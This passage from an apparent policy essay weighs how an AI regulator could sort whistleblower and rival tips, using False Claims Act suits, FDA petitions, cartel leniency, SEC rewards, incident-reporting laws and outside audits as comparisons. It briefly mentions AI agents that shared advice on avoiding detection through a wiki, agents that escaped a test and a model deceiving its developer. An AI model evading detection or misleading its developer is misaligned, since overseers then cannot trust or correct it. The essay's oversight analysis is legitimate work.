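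The second figure is much higher than declined suits usually produce. Most of it comes from two judgments, of $1.6 billion and $290 million, that are still under appeal, according to the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about $2.8 billion of the year's total recoveries to three verdicts under appeal. From October 1986 to September 2024, declined suits produced only 10% of the money from private suits.

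The share of suits that succeed is more useful here than the amount recovered. Mayrell, Windom and Friedman (2022), in *What New Data On FCA Enforcement Tells Us*, analysed government records of suits that ended between 2017 and September 2021. The government joined 28% to 41% of the suits that lasted until it decided whether to join. Of the suits it joined, 91% to 98% recovered money, compared with 9% to 14% of the others in most years. If the government joins 36% of suits, and 95% of those and 12% of the rest recover money, about 42% of all these suits do.

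That is a respectable rate for informants with a large financial motive, but it is only a rough guide to how many told the truth, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid a trial and informants sometimes lose good claims they cannot prove. The government also chooses the stronger cases, and its presence pressures companies to settle. The process is also slow. Half of the private suits that ended in 2021 had lasted more than 3.3 years, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model several times.

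Since the 2024 fiscal year, more than 45% of private suits have come from "data miners", who search public records for signs of fraud, according to Saul Ewing's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Solicits More Qui Tam Filings*. Mondaq's *DOJ's Focus on Data Mining Whistleblowers* notes that private suits used to come more often from insiders and sometimes from competitors. The Justice Department says that data miners' cases succeed less often than those the department starts itself. It moved to dismiss 25 private suits in 2025, compared with an earlier average of about six a year, LexBlog reported. An AI regulator that paid for tips should expect a similar surge from people who have software but no inside knowledge.

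### Accusers who gain from the damage

Medicine offers a closer parallel to one AI developer accusing another. A company that makes a brand-name drug can petition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to approve a cheaper copy, often arguing that the copy might be unsafe or might not work the same way. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, examined such petitions from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA granted 8%. It rejected 98% of those filed in the six months before a patent or similar protection expired, when delay was worth most to the petitioner.

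The FDA can refuse a request and still accept part of the science behind it, so 8% probably understates how often the petitioners had a point. Even so, it is lower than the 17% in the earlier worked example, where a rival accuses sound and faulty models alike. The petitioners lost little by being wrong, and a review that took months could earn them more than the petition cost, even if the FDA refused the request.

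Short sellers have a better record in some research. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* studied companies that fought short sellers with lawsuits, threats and calls for investigations. Over the following year, the companies' shares fell short of expected returns by about 2% a month, which compounds to roughly 21%. The short sellers were therefore usually right that the shares were overpriced, though this doesn't confirm any particular accusation.

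Anonymous attacks on companies seem less reliable than signed ones. In *Short and Distort*, Mitts (2020) examined 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking companies, published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall and then recover, which suggests that many of the articles misled investors. An author whose reputation suffers can start again under another name. Short sellers have their own money at stake whether or not they sign their work, so the difference probably has more to do with whether anyone can hold them to account later.

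### Cartel members who confess first

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices or divide up customers. Every member has broken the law and can prove that the others have too. Under US leniency rules, the first member to confess and cooperate escapes prosecution, while the others face fines and their managers may go to prison.

Leniency works by making cartel members distrust each other. Suppose exposure would cost a member a $100 million fine and $40 million in future cartel profits, and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding the cartel unaided. Silence has an expected cost of $28 million, while confessing first avoids the fine but costs the $40 million in profits, so the member stays silent. If it comes to believe there is also a 20% chance that another member will confess, the chance of exposure rises to 36% and the expected cost of silence to about $50 million.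 It should now confess, and the other members can make the same calculation.

In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began, provided it met the department's conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. This increase does not prove that the authorities caught more cartels, since some applicants may have confessed to arrangements that were already collapsing.

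Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for better evidence in the timing of cartel discoveries. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. US cases from 1985 to 2005 followed this pattern. The evidence from Europe is less clear. Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, found that the EU's 1996 programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half but found no sign that it deterred cartels.

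Leniency for the first company to report could also help expose facts that several AI companies would prefer to hide. Microsoft and OpenAI both had reason to keep quiet about the unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India. If the law had required a review, and the first company to report a missed one had escaped the penalty, each would have had to worry that the other would report first. But leniency gives companies a reason to report only if the law imposes a duty and a penalty for breaching it.

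### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied individual whistleblowers instead of legal cases. They drew 30 at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to collect 58 facts about each case, spending 90 minutes to three hours on most of them.

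At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, at least 33% had a grudge, and 27% had a financial incentive. Half reported the problem internally first, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organisation. At least two thirds first spoke up within a year of learning of the wrongdoing. Continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in cases where its end date was known.

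Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample has serious limits. It is small, mostly American, and includes only famous people whose reports succeeded. It can't show what makes people speak, because it has no comparison group of people who stayed silent, and it can't show how often whistleblowers are wrong. The moral motives are also hard to verify, although Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each person to avoid relying on flattering ones.

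The finding about grudges is useful despite these limits. All 30 people had something real to report, so an office that rejected every tip from someone with a grudge would have missed at least ten of their reports.

Harry Markopolos, one of the few outsiders in the sample, worked for an investment firm that wanted to match the returns of its competitor Bernard Madoff. He is also the only person in the sample whose motive may have been purely financial. He correctly concluded that Madoff's returns were impossible and began warning the SEC in 2000, but the fraud did not collapse until December 2008. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's investigators had never properly checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades took place.

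Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office, including anonymous reporting, advice for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and enough staff to read the tips. They also want to pay whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting penalty, as the SEC does, and perhaps a larger percentage than the SEC pays, because AI staff give up so much income.

### How agencies filter tips

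US agencies use several filters together.

- An informant who wants an SEC reward must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. Someone suing under the False Claims Act must give the government nearly all the important evidence they have.
- Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime. If the government declines a False Claims Act suit and a court finds it clearly frivolous, the informant may also have to pay the company's legal costs.
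- Rewards depend on success. The SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report* explains that the agency pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and only when penalties exceed $1 million.
- Some agencies ask about interests. A company that petitions the FDA against a competitor's drug must disclose who is paying for the petition, and certify that it has included the unfavourable information it knows about.
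- Officials check the claim themselves, for example by demanding documents or repeating a test.

These filters deter lies better than they deter worthless tips, because a reward that depends on success does not stop someone who can send a tip for free. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year and made awards in 31 enforcement actions, Phillips & Cohen reported. Most awards relate to tips from earlier years, so the ratio is only rough. A few people also send many of the worthless tips. According to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, two people sent about 14,000 tips in 2024, more than everybody else combined.

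Regulators still have to read the tips they receive. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 SEC staff do this work, and at 2025 levels each would have at least 540 tips to read. The FDA's disclosure rule helps officials decide how much to trust a petition, but it has not stopped weak petitions, and officials still have to answer them.

### Duties to report incidents

A regulator can avoid much of this sorting by requiring the developer to report problems itself. California and the EU both do so, with different triggers.

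| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control of a model, if they cause death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
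| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Most of these triggers require harm. In California, only the rule on deception covers a warning sign by itself. It applies when a model misleads its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The case of the agents that used the German wiki to exchange advice on avoiding detection might qualify, though a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that swapping test answers on a neglected website did not make a catastrophe more likely. The EU's rule on cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better, but a test like the one in India would probably have fallen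 outside both laws because it caused no known injury.

The developer also has to notice the incident, recognise what it is and decide to report it. In May and June OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble among their agents without understanding how serious it was. Even when reporting is mandatory, officials therefore still need somebody who can tell them about incidents the developer hasn't reported. This is a good reason to combine incident reporting with whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

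A duty to report changes little unless the fine for concealment is larger than what a company would lose by reporting. California's maximum fine is smaller than the value of the shares that one employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked when he left OpenAI. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the bad publicity from an honest report could easily cost more than the fine.

### Inspection by outsiders with direct access

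Tips and incident reports can only pass on what somebody already knows. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, so employees had no failed safety test to leak. The medicine killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that a medical association's laboratory ran the first toxicity test after doctors had reported deaths.

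*Certified Safe* proposes that developers of the largest AI models get a regulator's permission before training and again before release. During training, the regulator would list requirements for the model, the company would plan an experiment to test each one, and officials would verify the results. This process would not depend on anyone's motive for speaking, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the need for reliable experiments is one of the main obstacles. It also recommends better whistleblower protection, partly because a company could use a model internally without permission.

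The proposal is modeled on US aircraft certification and cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. US regulators had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing, which later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulators about the flight-control system involved in the crashes. Inspectors who rely on a company for information have some of the same weaknesses as regulators who wait for tips.

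Auditing shows what can happen when a company chooses its own inspector. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when another outsider exposed it. A 2002 law moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors. Auditors' share of exposures then rose from 6% to 24%, though the law also changed several other things, and the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen had frightened the whole profession.

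METR was in a similar position at OpenAI and Anthropic, which could decline to invite it back. The EU's AI Act has a stronger arrangement, in which the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer cannot choose or dismiss the experts. The Commission could still use competitors' tips to decide which models to examine first.

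### Which tools would carry over

Other regulators' rewards would transfer badly to AI safety tips. A percentage of a penalty is worth nothing if no law has been broken, and little under SB 53. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, an informant would receive $300,000 from the maximum California fine. Beri and Baker argue that a reward must stay below the penalty, because otherwise a company and an informant could arrange a violation and share the profit. Their rule would cap the reward for a single violation at under $1 million. A fixed payment for confirmed information about a serious danger would avoid the link to penalties, but officials would need a definition of "serious", which is still disputed for jailbreaks.

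Sworn statements and disclosure of interests would be much easier to adopt. When a company like Amazon warns officials about another company's model, the officials could ask for a short signed statement covering who ran the test, the exact prompts, which other models gave the same result, when the developer was told, and what shares or competing products the informant has. Officials would have learned from the answers whether the five other companies that called about Fable 5 had run their own tests. A penalty for lying would deter false statements of fact but could do little about exaggeration, because it is hard to prove that someone did not believe their own forecast.

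Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses and mistakes that harmed nobody to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. The reports can't show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary, but they can reveal a dangerous pattern before a crash.

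A similar system for AI could collect accounts of agents that escaped a test, alerts that staff misunderstood and reviews that were skipped. It would have to protect the reporter from the employer as well as from the regulator. Anonymizing reports would also be harder than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly the same aircraft. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a detailed report might identify both the developer and the few people who could have written it.
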